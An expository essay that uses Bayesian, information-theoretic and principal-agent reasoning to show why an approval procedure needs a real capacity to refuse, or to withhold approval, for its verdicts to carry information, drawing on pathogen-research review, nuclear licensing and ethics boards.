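# Whether an approval procedure must be able to refuse in order to carry information

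## What an approval can tell you

In an approval procedure, a person or body examines a proposal and gives a verdict before the proposal goes ahead. Judges examine applications for warrants, regulators examine drugs and reactors, and AI developers examine their own models before releasing them. Outsiders usually see only the verdict, and most of them take a "yes" as a reason to think better of whatever received it. How good a reason it is depends on what the procedure would have done with something worse.

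The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs such a procedure for some of the riskiest biology it funds. Since December 2017, before funding work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, meaning one that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, an HHS agency must refer the project to a departmental committee, the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) Review Group. The committee can find the work acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers change certain experiments or add safeguards. *Global Pandemics* (November 2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper, reported that the committee had reviewed three projects and approved all three.

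Three approvals out of three are very weak evidence that the committee approved everything, though it might have. If it had announced a fourth approval the next morning, that record would have given someone living next to the laboratory little reason to dismiss the approval as evidence of safety.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A *proposal* is anything submitted for approval. It is either *sound* or *unsound*, and the reviewer does not know which. The *verdict* is the procedure's output, which can be approval, refusal, referral to someone else, or no answer. The *base rate* is the share of proposals that are sound before review. A *false approval* is the approval of an unsound proposal, and a *false refusal* is the refusal of a sound one.

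In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) built about the simplest possible model of a reviewer who sometimes rejects sound proposals and sometimes approves unsound ones. It needs three numbers: the base rate *b*, the chance *p* that the reviewer approves a sound proposal, and the chance *q* that the reviewer approves an unsound one. The reviewer does some filtering if *q* is smaller than *p*.

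How much an observer learns from an approval depends on its *likelihood ratio*, *p* divided by *q*, which is how many times as likely a sound proposal is to be approved as an unsound one. The measure is standard in medical testing. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) illustrates it with smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked at least 40 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year), compared with 2 of 144 patients without it. The ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of the disease. A history of 20 to 40 pack-years was found in 16.9% of patients with the disease and 16.7% of those without it. That ratio is 1.01, so a doctor learns almost nothing from such a history about whether a patient has the disease.

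Bayes' rule says what to do with the ratio. In words: the odds that a proposal is sound, once the approval is known, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In symbols:

P(sound | approved) / P(unsound | approved) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*p* / *q*]

or, as a probability rather than as odds:

P(sound | approved) = *bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*]

In Deeks and Altman's example, a patient starts with a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 0.11. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20.4 gives odds of 2.27, or a probability of 69%. With a ratio of 1, the probability would have stayed at 10%.

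Each possible result has its own likelihood ratio, and Deeks and Altman warn that combining several results into two can lose information. Combining verdicts can lose information too. "Acceptable" and "acceptable if you change these experiments" are both approvals, but an observer may have reason to interpret them differently.

### A hundred proposals

In this example, three reviewers judge the same 100 proposals, 80 of which are sound. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B approves 76 of the sound proposals and 10 of the unsound ones. Reviewer C decides each one by tossing a fair coin, and so approves on average 40 of the sound proposals and 10 of the unsound ones.

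| | Sound approved (of 80) | Unsound approved (of 20) | Approval rate | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance of being sound after a yes | Chance of being sound after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 80% | (never says no) |
| Reviewer B | 76 | 10 | 86% | 1.9 | 88.4% | 28.6% |
| Reviewer C | 40 | 10 | 50% | 1 | 80% | 80% |

An approval from A leaves an observer's estimate unchanged at 80%. A is a *constant procedure*, meaning that it gives every submission the same verdict, so *p* and *q* are both 1. An approval from B raises the estimate to 88.4%, because odds of 4 to 1 multiplied by 1.9 give 7.6 to 1. An approval from C leaves the estimate at 80%, as A's does, even though C refuses half the pile, far more than B does.

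An approval raises confidence in a proposal only if *p*/*q* is above 1. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, *q* must be below 1, so the procedure must withhold approval from some unsound proposals. It therefore needs a *capacity to refuse*, meaning that it would not approve some proposals that might really be submitted. A reviewer who would turn down only a blank form is no different from Reviewer A on any actual pile. Reviewer C shows that this capacity is not sufficient, because the procedure must also refuse unsound proposals at a higher rate than sound ones.

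B's approval is also only modest evidence. It raises the observer's estimate of the probability that a proposal is sound by about eight percentage points, while B's refusal lowers it by more than fifty. B catches only half of the unsound proposals and approves the rest. If B still approved the 76 sound proposals but let through one unsound proposal instead of ten, an approved proposal would have a 98.7% chance of being sound. Most of the value of an approval therefore comes from a low *q*, and *q* is the number that outsiders find hardest to observe.

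The 88.4% figure depends on the mix of proposals as well as on B. If half the proposals were sound, 65.5% of those B approved would be sound; if 95% were sound, the figure would be 97.3%. Deeks and Altman make the equivalent point about medical tests, where the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested and rarely carries over to another group. An agency whose approved projects turned out well may have a good reviewer or merely good applicants.

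### Cannot refuse, has never refused, seldom refuses

People who call an approval procedure a rubber stamp usually point to its approval record. In *Radioactive Rubberstamp*, a Greenpeace campaign piece, Riccio (2011) objected that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never denied a reactor operator's application to renew its licence, and concluded that the process was not legitimate. Critics of the US foreign-intelligence surveillance court make much the same argument from its approval rate.

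The inference conflates three conditions. A procedure that *cannot refuse* would approve any proposal it might actually receive. A procedure that *has never refused* may be unable to, or it may be able to and have had no occasion to do so. A procedure that *seldom refuses* is able to and has done so. Only the inability to refuse makes an approval uninformative by definition. In the other two conditions, how much an approval tells you depends on *p* and *q*, neither of which can be determined from a count of approvals.

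Part of the difficulty is that a committee that sometimes refuses can still approve several cases in a row by chance. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for them: if an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, its true rate may still be as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A committee with 60 approvals and no refusals could thus have an underlying refusal rate as high as 5%. A longer run lowers this upper limit but never brings it to zero. For three approvals the rule is too rough, but the exact calculation behind it gives an upper limit of 63%. A committee that refused half its cases would approve the first three one time in eight. These figures treat the cases as independent,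 which real cases may not be.

More data would not solve the rest of the problem, because the approval rate, *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, is one observed number that depends on three unknown ones. B's rate of 86% could come from a perfect reviewer if 86% of the proposals were sound, or from a lottery that passes 86% of everything. A perfect reviewer who receives only sound proposals will have the same record as A. The pathogen committee does receive filtered proposals, since every project that reaches it has already passed scientific peer review, but a scientifically excellent experiment may still be too dangerous to run.

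*Withheld approval* is a more useful category than refusal. It covers any outcome other than approval, including silence, delay, referral and withdrawal after a warning. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* includes applications that operators withdrew, among them one for Crystal River 3 in Florida in February 2013. The NRC neither approved nor denied that application, but it would be a mistake to count it as a hidden refusal, because the plant shut permanently two weeks later and had no use for a longer licence. For the pathogen committee, the Congressional Research Service could find no public figures on how many researchers had withdrawn a project after referral.

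An outsider who concluded in 2022, from the committee's three approvals, that it could not refuse would have been wrong. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, coordinates the reviews, and its *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* now lists four projects. The committee judged the enhanced-pathogen parts of two of them, referred in 2019 and 2024, "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed".

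It is not clear that the record in 2022 was three approvals out of three. The Congressional Research Service had counted the project referred in 2019 as one of the three approved. An earlier official account by HHS also described part of that project's enhanced-pathogen work as acceptable with extra safeguards, and reported that the funding agency decided on its own to spend the money on something else. According to ASPR, the committee found the work unacceptable. These two accounts conflict, and outsiders have little evidence to settle which is right. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a third account, in which three of the four projects went ahead after changes or cuts that made them acceptable and the fourth got no money. One could honestly report this history as three approvals out of four or as two refusals out of four.

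Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that the agency had not denied funding or approval to any pathogen project because of its risks. But officials also said that the biosafety committees at the FDA and two sister agencies do not approve a project until the researchers have dealt with every concern. If that is accurate, these committees routinely withhold approval, and an approval from them could carry a good deal of information even though they have never issued a final refusal.

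An observer judging a reviewer who has never refused a proposal should consider more than the record of approvals. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that could happen but have not happened yet, recommends using all the available information instead of falling back on a cautious upper bound. For an approval procedure, that information would include its written criteria, what happens to proposals that never get a final answer, who can overrule the reviewer, and what consequences the reviewer would face for refusing.

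### What a review is for

The discussion so far has treated an approval as a message to an observer. A review can also change whether and how a proposal goes ahead, and it can deter people from submitting unsound proposals. People often judge review procedures as if informing observers were their only function.

The P3CO committee's approval doesn't settle whether a project is funded, because the committee only advises and the funding agency decides. According to HHS's earlier account of the 2019 project, the committee found some of the work acceptable, but the agency declined to fund it. The committee approved two projects referred in 2018 but recommended changes to reduce the risk, and those changes became terms of the awards. A committee that only gives conditional approvals can therefore still change a great deal of research.

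*Decision value* is the benefit a verdict brings by changing what someone does. Suppose a sound proposal brings a gain of 1 when it goes ahead and an unsound one brings a loss of *L*. Letting all 100 proposals through yields 80 − 20*L*, stopping them all yields nothing, and following Reviewer B yields 76 − 10*L*. Following B is the best of the three only when *L* is between 0.4 and 7.6. Below 0.4, unsound proposals do so little harm that it is better to go ahead even when B says no. Above 7.6, they do so much harm that it is better to stop even the proposals B approves. B's likelihood ratio is 1.9 whatever the value of *L*, so the verdicts are always equally informative, but a sensible decision-maker would ignore them outside that range.

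Sah and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to second reviews. They argue that once one reviewer has approved a project, a second review is pointless if the project would go ahead even if the second reviewer rejected it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these functions. Mathematical results and strategic models show what an approval can convey and how applicants and reviewers respond to the prospect of refusal. Approval records give an approval rate but little information about *q*, which experimenters can measure directly by submitting proposals they know to be unsound. Market prices indicate whether observers learned anything from a verdict. Accident inquiries and AI developers' release decisions give case-by-case evidence of whether the people in charge could really have refused.

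## What information theory, statistics and computing prove

If a procedure gives every proposal the same verdict, an observer learns nothing from that verdict about whether a proposal is sound. This follows from Bayes' rule. Information theory offers a second proof, and it can also measure how much an informative reviewer's verdicts reveal. The proof relies on *entropy*, a measure in bits of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because it always lands heads.

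### Zero bits

Write *V* for the verdict and *S* for whether the proposal is sound. The entropy of a yes-or-no verdict is

H(*V*) = −P(yes) log₂ P(yes) − P(no) log₂ P(no)

A procedure that always approves has P(yes) = 1 and P(no) = 0, so the formula becomes −1 × log₂ 1 − 0 × log₂ 0. The first term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0. In the second, log₂ 0 is undefined, but mathematicians set 0 × log 0 to zero because *x* log *x* approaches zero as *x* does. The essay *Yes And Requires the Possibility of No Because* makes the same calculation and concludes that you learn nothing by asking a question whose answer you already know.

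The next step brings in *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the verdict reduces uncertainty about soundness:

I(*S*; *V*) = H(*V*) − H(*V* | *S*)

Here H(*V* | *S*) is the average uncertainty about the verdict that remains for someone who knows whether the proposal is sound. It cannot be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed H(*V*). Mutual information cannot be negative either, because learning a fact never makes a careful reasoner less certain on average. So when H(*V*) is 0, the mutual information is also 0. The proof holds for any base rate and any amount of effort by the reviewer, and also for a reviewer who always refuses.

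Mutual information also equals H(*S*) − H(*S* | *V*), which is easier to calculate. In the example of 100 proposals, 80 of them sound, the uncertainty before review is 0.722 bits. After a yes from Reviewer B, a proposal has an 88.4% chance of being sound, which leaves 0.519 bits of uncertainty. After a no, the chance is 28.6%, which leaves 0.863 bits. B approves 86% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.86 × 0.519 + 0.14 × 0.863 = 0.567 bits. B's verdict therefore provides 0.155 bits of information, a little over a fifth of the original uncertainty.

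| | Entropy of the verdict | Uncertainty about soundness after the verdict | Information about soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A (approves everything) | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.155 |
| Reviewer C (tosses a coin) | 1 | 0.722 | 0 |
| A reviewer who refuses everything | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |

C's verdicts are as unpredictable as verdicts can be, but they are just as unpredictable to someone who knows which proposals are sound.

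An observer is *more* uncertain after a refusal from B than before it, because 28.6% is closer to even odds than 80% is. The refusal is still by far B's most informative result, since it makes a confident observer doubtful.

The same result holds for statistical tests. Suppose a test's null hypothesis is that a proposal is unsound, and approval means that the test has rejected this hypothesis. Then *q* is the test's false-positive rate and *p* is its *power*, the chance that it approves a sound proposal. If the two are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and approval is no evidence of soundness. For example, a test that ignores the data and approves 5% of proposals at random has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 5%. A test with the same false-positive rate and 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 16. An observer who knows that a reviewer approves only 5% of unsound proposals therefore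 also needs to know what share of sound proposals the reviewer approves.

### More informative for whom?

Ranking reviewers by bits can mislead someone who has to act on their verdicts. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter comparison in the early 1950s. One source of information dominates another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever they stand to gain or lose. This holds exactly when the second source is a *garbling* of the first, a result known as Blackwell's theorem and restated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026). Garbling a verdict means replacing it at random, with odds that depend only on the verdict and not on the proposal.

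B dominates C, for example, because anyone who has B's verdict can ignore it and toss a coin. Writing "approved" every time instead reproduces A. A constant procedure is a garbling of every other procedure, so it is at the bottom of Blackwell's ordering, along with C.

Higher up in Blackwell's ordering, many sources of information cannot be compared. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the criterion "quite demanding". Suppose a stricter Reviewer D approves 40 of the 80 sound proposals and only 1 of the 20 unsound ones. A proposal that D approves has a 97.6% chance of being sound, but D also rejects half of the sound proposals. D's verdict carries about 0.119 bits, less than B's.

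Even so, some people should prefer D. Someone who gains 1 from each sound proposal that goes ahead and loses 10 from each unsound one gets 40 − 10 = 30 by following D. Following B gets them 76 − 100 = −24, which is worse than stopping everything. If they lose only 1 from each unsound proposal, B is better, by 66 to 39. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains more generally that the amount of information is not all that matters, because only some of it may be relevant to a given decision.

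### Tests that cannot fail

The idea is much older than the mathematics. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They held that a bad life proved a woman's guilt, and that a good life did too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who saw a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

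Karl Popper based his philosophy of science on a similar complaint. He thought that followers of Freud and Adler could explain any human behaviour, including a man drowning a child and a man dying in an attempt to save one. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, and astronomers could have found that prediction wrong during the 1919 eclipse. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out some observation that someone could make. In an approval procedure, the ability to refuse plays the same role.

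One objection to Popper concerns claims like "there is a black swan somewhere". Nobody can falsify this claim, because the swan might always be in a lake nobody has checked, but one sighting proves it. Popper knew about such claims and was willing to put them outside science. That may be tolerable in a definition of science, but it would be a mistake to use the same rule to decide which positive answers to trust, since a sighting is about as good as evidence gets.

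Falsifiability is also a weak requirement, since Reviewer C meets it by tossing a coin. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes a stricter one called *severity*, under which a result supports a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. For an approval, that probability is 1 − *q*, which is zero for A and 50% for both B and C. But C fails the requirement of fit, because C is no more likely to approve a sound proposal than an unsound one.

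The usual objection to severity concerns base rates. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of sound proposals and 1% of unsound ones, which is a severe test by most standards. If only 100 of 100,000 proposals are sound, the reviewer will approve 95 sound proposals and 999 unsound ones, so an approved proposal has less than a 9% chance of being sound. Mayo answers that the share of true claims in a pool does not measure how well anyone has tested a particular claim. That reply is fair when the claim is a law of physics and nobody can say what the pool would be. It is less convincing for approvals, because applications do arrive in pools and the people affected care how many of the approved ones are bad.

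### Conservation of expected evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gave the name *conservation of expected evidence* to a rule that statisticians know as a case of the law of iterated expectations. The average of an observer's estimates after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is, must equal the estimate beforehand. For a procedure that answers yes or no:

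*b* = P(yes) × P(sound | yes) + P(no) × P(sound | no)

For B, this is 0.86 × 0.884 + 0.14 × 0.286 = 0.80. If a yes raises confidence, a no must lower it. If a no never happens, P(yes) is 1 and the equation reduces to P(sound | yes) = *b*, which is the zero-information result.

The equation also puts a limit on procedures that seldom refuse. The last term cannot be negative, so P(sound | yes) can be at most *b* divided by the approval rate. Suppose a committee approves 99% of submissions and 80% of submissions are sound. Its approval cannot raise anyone's estimate above 80.8%, no matter how expert its members are. If 99% of submissions are sound, the limit is 100%, and the committee could be perfect. A very high approval rate is therefore compatible with good reviewing only when nearly everything submitted is sound. (In that case there was little uncertainty for the committee to remove.)

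Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* describes a man who holds a belief with 80% confidence and enjoys its social benefits. He decides not to look for evidence, which would probably raise his confidence to 90% but might lower it to 10%. By conservation of expected evidence, the chance of the drop is one in eight.

The rule allows an observer to predict which way a verdict will probably move their estimate. People sometimes think it doesn't, and Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that they are ignoring the size of the movement. For example, an observer can be 86% sure that B's next verdict will raise their estimate, as the likely rise of about 8 percentage points balances the unlikely fall of about 51.

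A more serious limitation is that the rule constrains an observer's expectations only given their beliefs about the reviewer, which may be wrong. Someone who mistakes Reviewer A for Reviewer B will raise their estimate of the probability that a proposal is sound to 88.4% after each approval. Their reasoning will be consistent, but they will be overconfident, because only 80% of A's approved proposals are sound.

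So the observer needs to know how the reviewer reaches a conclusion. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two sealed boxes for sale, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that the client's box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour, leaving out the rest. Nothing added above the conclusion can change whether it is correlated with the diamond's location. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then writes down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different conclusion.

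On this view, a long report in support of an approval is no evidence that the reviewer might have refused. But ignoring the report altogether would be a mistake, one Demski describes having made. Taken literally, that policy would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof because the mathematician had looked only for proofs and never for counterexamples. Demski instead proposes asking how good a case a motivated arguer could be expected to make, then adjusting for how much better or worse the actual case is.

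### Yes requires only the possibility of silence

The title of Garrabrant's post has become a popular slogan for all this, and in many settings it is good advice. One of the post's examples is a group choosing an activity that will work only if everyone wants to do it. They all say they are keen, but saying otherwise would have been awkward, and the activity goes badly.

The slogan overstates what the mathematics requires, though. A yes can be conclusive even if the procedure cannot produce a no. Demski's corrected version is "'Yes' only requires the possibility of silence."

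A standard example from computer science is testing whether a program will ever stop by running it and announcing "yes" if it does. If it never stops, you will wait for ever without being able to announce "no". This is a *semi-decision procedure*, which halts with a yes in the positive cases and otherwise may keep running. The test's yes is conclusive because a program that never stops cannot produce one, so in the notation used for reviewers, *q* is exactly 0.

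Nobody can extend the procedure so that it also reliably answers "no" for every program that runs for ever. Alan Turing proved what amounts to this in 1936. Suppose that a program called Checker could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on any given input. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's text as its input and uses Checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If Checker's output is "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop; if the output is "no", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when Checker's output is that it doesn't, so Checker is wrong about Contrary, and no such Checker can exist. A procedure that reliably confirmed that programs run for ever can't exist either, because you could build Checker by running it alongside the original procedure and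 waiting for one of them to finish.

A reviewer of this kind might approve a proposal only after finding a rigorous proof that it is sound. Suppose the reviewer finds proofs for 8 of the 80 sound proposals and for none of the unsound ones. An approved proposal is then certain to be sound. Of the other 92, 72 are sound, or 78.3%, so the lack of approval should barely lower an observer's confidence in a proposal. Average information is a poor guide to the strength of a single approval, since this reviewer's verdict carries only 0.027 bits on average, less than a fifth of B's figure, even though each approval is better evidence than any of B's.

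Demski's stranger example is a check for dreaming. When awake, Demski can look around, consider carefully whether this is a dream, and conclude that it isn't. When asleep, Demski never manages to do this. Demski argues that completing the check is therefore good evidence of being awake, although the check never returns the answer "dreaming". Demski is more confident of the mathematics than of this application, which seems right, because a dreamer can dream of having done the check. A yes from a procedure that runs only in the good cases is conclusive for people who can tell a real run from an imitation, but others can be misled, as they can by a forged certificate.

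### Reviewers who may not disapprove

Under US rules on research with human subjects, some reviewers can approve a study but cannot reject it. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee at a university or hospital, normally considers a study at a meeting. For certain kinds of study that pose no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to approved studies, the chair or another experienced member can do the review alone. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at 45 CFR 46.110, gives these expedited reviewers all the board's powers "except that the reviewers may not disapprove the research", which only the full board can do.

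An expedited approval can carry information even though the reviewer cannot refuse a study. According to HHS's *Expedited Review Procedures Guidance* (2003), the reviewer can approve the study, require changes before approving it, or refer it to the full board. The reviewer must also apply the same criteria as the board, including that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the selection of subjects is fair. Neither the reviewer nor the board is supposed to approve a study that fails any required criterion.

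The regulations also stop researchers from getting around the board through university officials, who may block a study that the board has approved but may not approve one that it hasn't. Without that rule, a reviewer's failure to approve might have no consequences.

Withholding approval can therefore serve the same purpose as refusing, provided that it happens more often with unsound proposals and continues for as long as the problem does. An expedited reviewer, for example, is forbidden to refuse a proposal but can keep withholding approval. In improvised theatre, performers accept each other's premises and build on them, and some people recommend similar manners for intellectual discussion. *Yes And Requires the Possibility of No Because* warns that errors then accumulate, because nobody keeps saying no until the confusion is resolved.

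All this describes only formal powers. A reviewer who finds referral embarrassing or tiresome could approve everything without breaking the rule against disapproval. Finding out what ethics boards actually do requires sending them planted proposals.

### Applicants who try to get through

In the theory of *interactive proofs*, a reviewer called the verifier checks the claims of an applicant called the prover, who may be lying. A verifier is *complete* if an honest prover with a true claim will almost certainly convince it. It is *sound* if every prover with a false claim has at most a small chance of convincing it. (Soundness here describes the verifier, not the proposal under review.) A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, while one that rejects everything is sound but useless, because it also rejects every true claim.

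In a standard illustration, the prover claims that two balls have different colours, but the verifier is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. The verifier shows the prover one ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The prover has to say whether the verifier swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover will be right every time, but otherwise the prover can only guess and has a 50% chance of being right in each round. After 20 rounds, a lying prover has less than one chance in a million of getting every answer right.

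Repetition reduces *q* from a half to almost zero while *p* stays at 1. Repeated reviews by Reviewer B would probably achieve much less, because B would tend to miss the same things each time. The verifier's method works because each round uses a fresh coin toss that the prover cannot see, which makes the rounds independent.

The definition of a sound verifier also covers every possible prover, including the most cunning. B's *q* of 50% is only an average over the 20 unsound proposals that happened to arrive. If applicants learned which faults B overlooks, they could submit proposals with only those faults, and *q* would rise towards 1 without any change in B. An approval can therefore be good evidence when applicants are honest but nearly worthless when they are determined to cheat.

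### When every answer is yes

A procedure that approves every proposal can still be informative if its approvals differ in some other way that an observer can see. Suppose Reviewer E approves all 100 proposals but takes a week over some and six months over others. The quick group contains 76 sound proposals and 10 unsound ones, and the slow group contains 4 and 10. These are the same two groups as B's under different labels, so an observer who can see the dates learns 0.155 bits, as much as from B, while one who sees only a list of approved proposals learns nothing.

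If *T* is the time that the review took, the general rule is

I(*S*; *V*, *T*) = I(*S*; *V*) + I(*S*; *T* | *V*)

When *V* never varies, the first term on the right is zero and all the information comes from the delay. Conditions and written reasons can carry information in the same way. It makes sense to count them as part of the verdict, because the verdict is the procedure's whole output and the word "approved" is only part of it. In Blackwell's terms, the bare list is a garbling of the full record, so nobody can make better decisions with the list than with the record.

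A delay or a condition is informative only if observers can see it and it varies with the proposal's soundness. A six-month delay caused by a backlog gives observers no information about the proposal, and neither does a condition that the reviewer attaches to every approval.

Conditions can also change the proposal. If an expedited reviewer requires modifications and then approves the study, the reviewer has approved a different study from the one submitted, and the original was never approved. The University of Richmond's *Application of Policies to Proposals* likewise lists approval "with conditions" among the ways the ethics board may *not* approve a proposal, along with disapproving it and returning it for more information.

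Like delays, the reasons given for a recommendation can carry information even when the recommendation is always to approve. Suppose an applicant hires a consultant who always recommends approval. The consultant can cite a successful independent test for 60% of sound proposals but only 10% of unsound ones, and does so whenever possible. If 80% of all proposals are sound, a proposal has a 96% chance of being sound when the recommendation cites the test and a 64% chance when it doesn't.

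A lack of stated reasons counts against a proposal only to the extent that a reviewer with good reasons would have stated them. Demski notes that people can have good grounds for a belief without being able to articulate them. Still, published reasons can keep a procedure from looking arbitrary. The University of Richmond warns that its board might approve a faculty member's proposal and disapprove an identical one from a student because it judged the student's experience inadequate. Someone who saw only the two protocols and the two verdicts might think the board was deciding at random.

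### A refusal that changes nothing

Even an informative verdict can be useless to the person who receives it. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes ranking sources of information for all decisions at once, as Blackwell did, from working out what a source is worth for one decision. A verdict's value for one decision is how well you would do by choosing the best action after each possible verdict, minus how well you would do by choosing without a verdict.

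Suppose a company gains 1 from releasing a sound product and loses a third from releasing an unsound one, so it should release a product whenever the chance that it is sound exceeds 25%. Before any review the chance is 80%. After a refusal from B it falls to 28.6%, which is still above the threshold, so the company should release the product whatever B's verdict is. The refusal gives the company information about the product, but its decision value is zero because it doesn't change what the company should do.

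In the earlier calculation, obeying B's refusals improved the result only if an unsound proposal lost more than 0.4. Here, releasing all 100 products yields about 73.3, compared with about 72.7 from obeying B.

A perfect reviewer would raise the total to 80, so the company should pay at most 6.7 for any review of the whole pile, and nothing for B's review. If B caught 19 of the 20 unsound products instead of 10, a refused product would have only a 17.4% chance of being sound. The company should then cancel refused products, and following B would yield about 75.7.

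## How the prospect of refusal changes what is submitted

In the earlier examples, the hundred proposals arrived no matter who judged them, but real applicants choose what to submit. A drug company usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it has to pay for a clinical trial before the regulator will consider approval. If the company expects the drug to fail, it may not run the trial. A reviewer's power to refuse can therefore improve the pool of proposals before anyone reviews them.

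Statisticians study this as *principal-agent hypothesis testing*. The *principal* is whoever sets the test, such as a regulator. The *agent* is the applicant, who has private information and wants the reward for passing. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), a statistical rule in this setting both evaluates the data from an experiment and affects whether anyone runs the experiment.

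### When bluffing does not pay

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a company that can pay $10 million for a trial. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A drug that works has an 80% chance of passing the trial, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance.

Suppose a company's drug doesn't work but has a 5% chance of passing a $10 million trial and being approved. If approval is worth $100 million, that chance is worth $5 million, so running the trial loses $5 million on average and the company stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, the chance is worth $50 million, and the company gains $40 million on average by applying. Every other company with a useless drug will apply for the same reason. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless, although the regulator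 has not changed the test.

In general, let *R* be the prize for approval and *K* the cost of applying, with *p* and *q* again the chances that a sound and an unsound proposal pass. An applicant who knows that its proposal is unsound stays away if

*qR* < *K*

This is the deterrence condition. The regulator also wants sound proposals to come in, which requires *pR* > *K*. Both conditions hold when

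*K*/*p* < *R* < *K*/*q*

With the figures above, the prize has to be between $12.5 million and $200 million to attract sound proposals and deter unsound ones. The top of this range is *p*/*q* times the bottom, so the range widens as the likelihood ratio of an approval rises. If the reviewer tosses a coin, *p* equals *q* and no prize works, because any prize that attracts sound proposals also attracts unsound ones. The threat of refusal improves the pool only if unsound proposals are more likely to be refused than sound ones.

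A regulator can rarely choose the prize, so it has to deter bluffing by choosing the test. For a $1 billion prize, *q* must be below 1%. Bates and colleagues use 0.5%, which again gives the bluffing company an expected loss of $5 million.

### A thousand products

This invented example keeps the costs, prizes and 5% false-approval rate from the drug case. There are 1,000 products, half of them sound, and each developer knows whether its own is sound. The test passes 90% of sound products.

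| | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate | Share of approved products that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% test, $100 million prize | 500 | 450 | 90% | 100% |
| 5% test, $1 billion prize | 1,000 | 475 | 47.5% | 94.7% |

If the reviewer approves everything, everyone applies and an approval carries no information. If the reviewer uses the test and the prize is small, only developers of sound products apply. If the prize is large, everyone applies despite the test, and the reviewer approves 450 sound products and 25 unsound ones.

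The approval rates of these procedures do not indicate how reliable their approvals are. The procedure that approves 90% has the most reliable approvals, ahead of the one with the lowest rate, 47.5%. The procedure that approves 100% has the least reliable approvals.

The same reviewer applies the same test in the last two rows. When the prize goes up, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 52.5% because developers submit products that they know to be unsound. They spend an extra $5 billion testing these products, and 25 of them reach the market. A newspaper might well report, mistakenly, that the reviewer had become much tougher.

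With the small prize, all 50 refusals are mistakes. An auditor who checked the refused applications would find that every product was sound and might recommend abolishing the review. If the test passed every sound product instead of 90% of them, all 500 applications would be approved. Those approvals would still be completely reliable, even though nothing in the record would show that the reviewer could refuse.

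### Where the information is

With the small prize, an observer who understands the developers' incentives knows that a product is sound as soon as its developer applies. The verdict then adds no information. An approval cannot make the observer more certain, and a refusal shouldn't make them less certain, because they know that the test fails one sound product in ten.

The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each product. With the small prize, the developer's decision whether to apply removes all of it, so the verdict adds no information. With the large prize, every developer applies, so only the verdict is informative, and it removes 0.62 bits on average. If the reviewer approves everything, neither the decision to apply nor the verdict reduces the observer's uncertainty.

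Someone who sees only the list of approved products can rely on it without working any of this out. In the small-prize case, no unsound products are submitted, so none are approved, although the reviewer would approve 5% of any that were submitted.

The review is not redundant. If developers learned that the reviewer would no longer refuse anything, all 1,000 would apply, and the share of approved products that are sound would fall from 100% to 50%. Approval carries information because developers with unsound products choose not to apply, expecting to be refused. The reviewer's files therefore contain no record of those products. Court records on warrant applications are hard to interpret for the same reason.

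### Applicants who are not sure

The result for the small prize depends on developers knowing for certain whether their products work. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies rarely know this.

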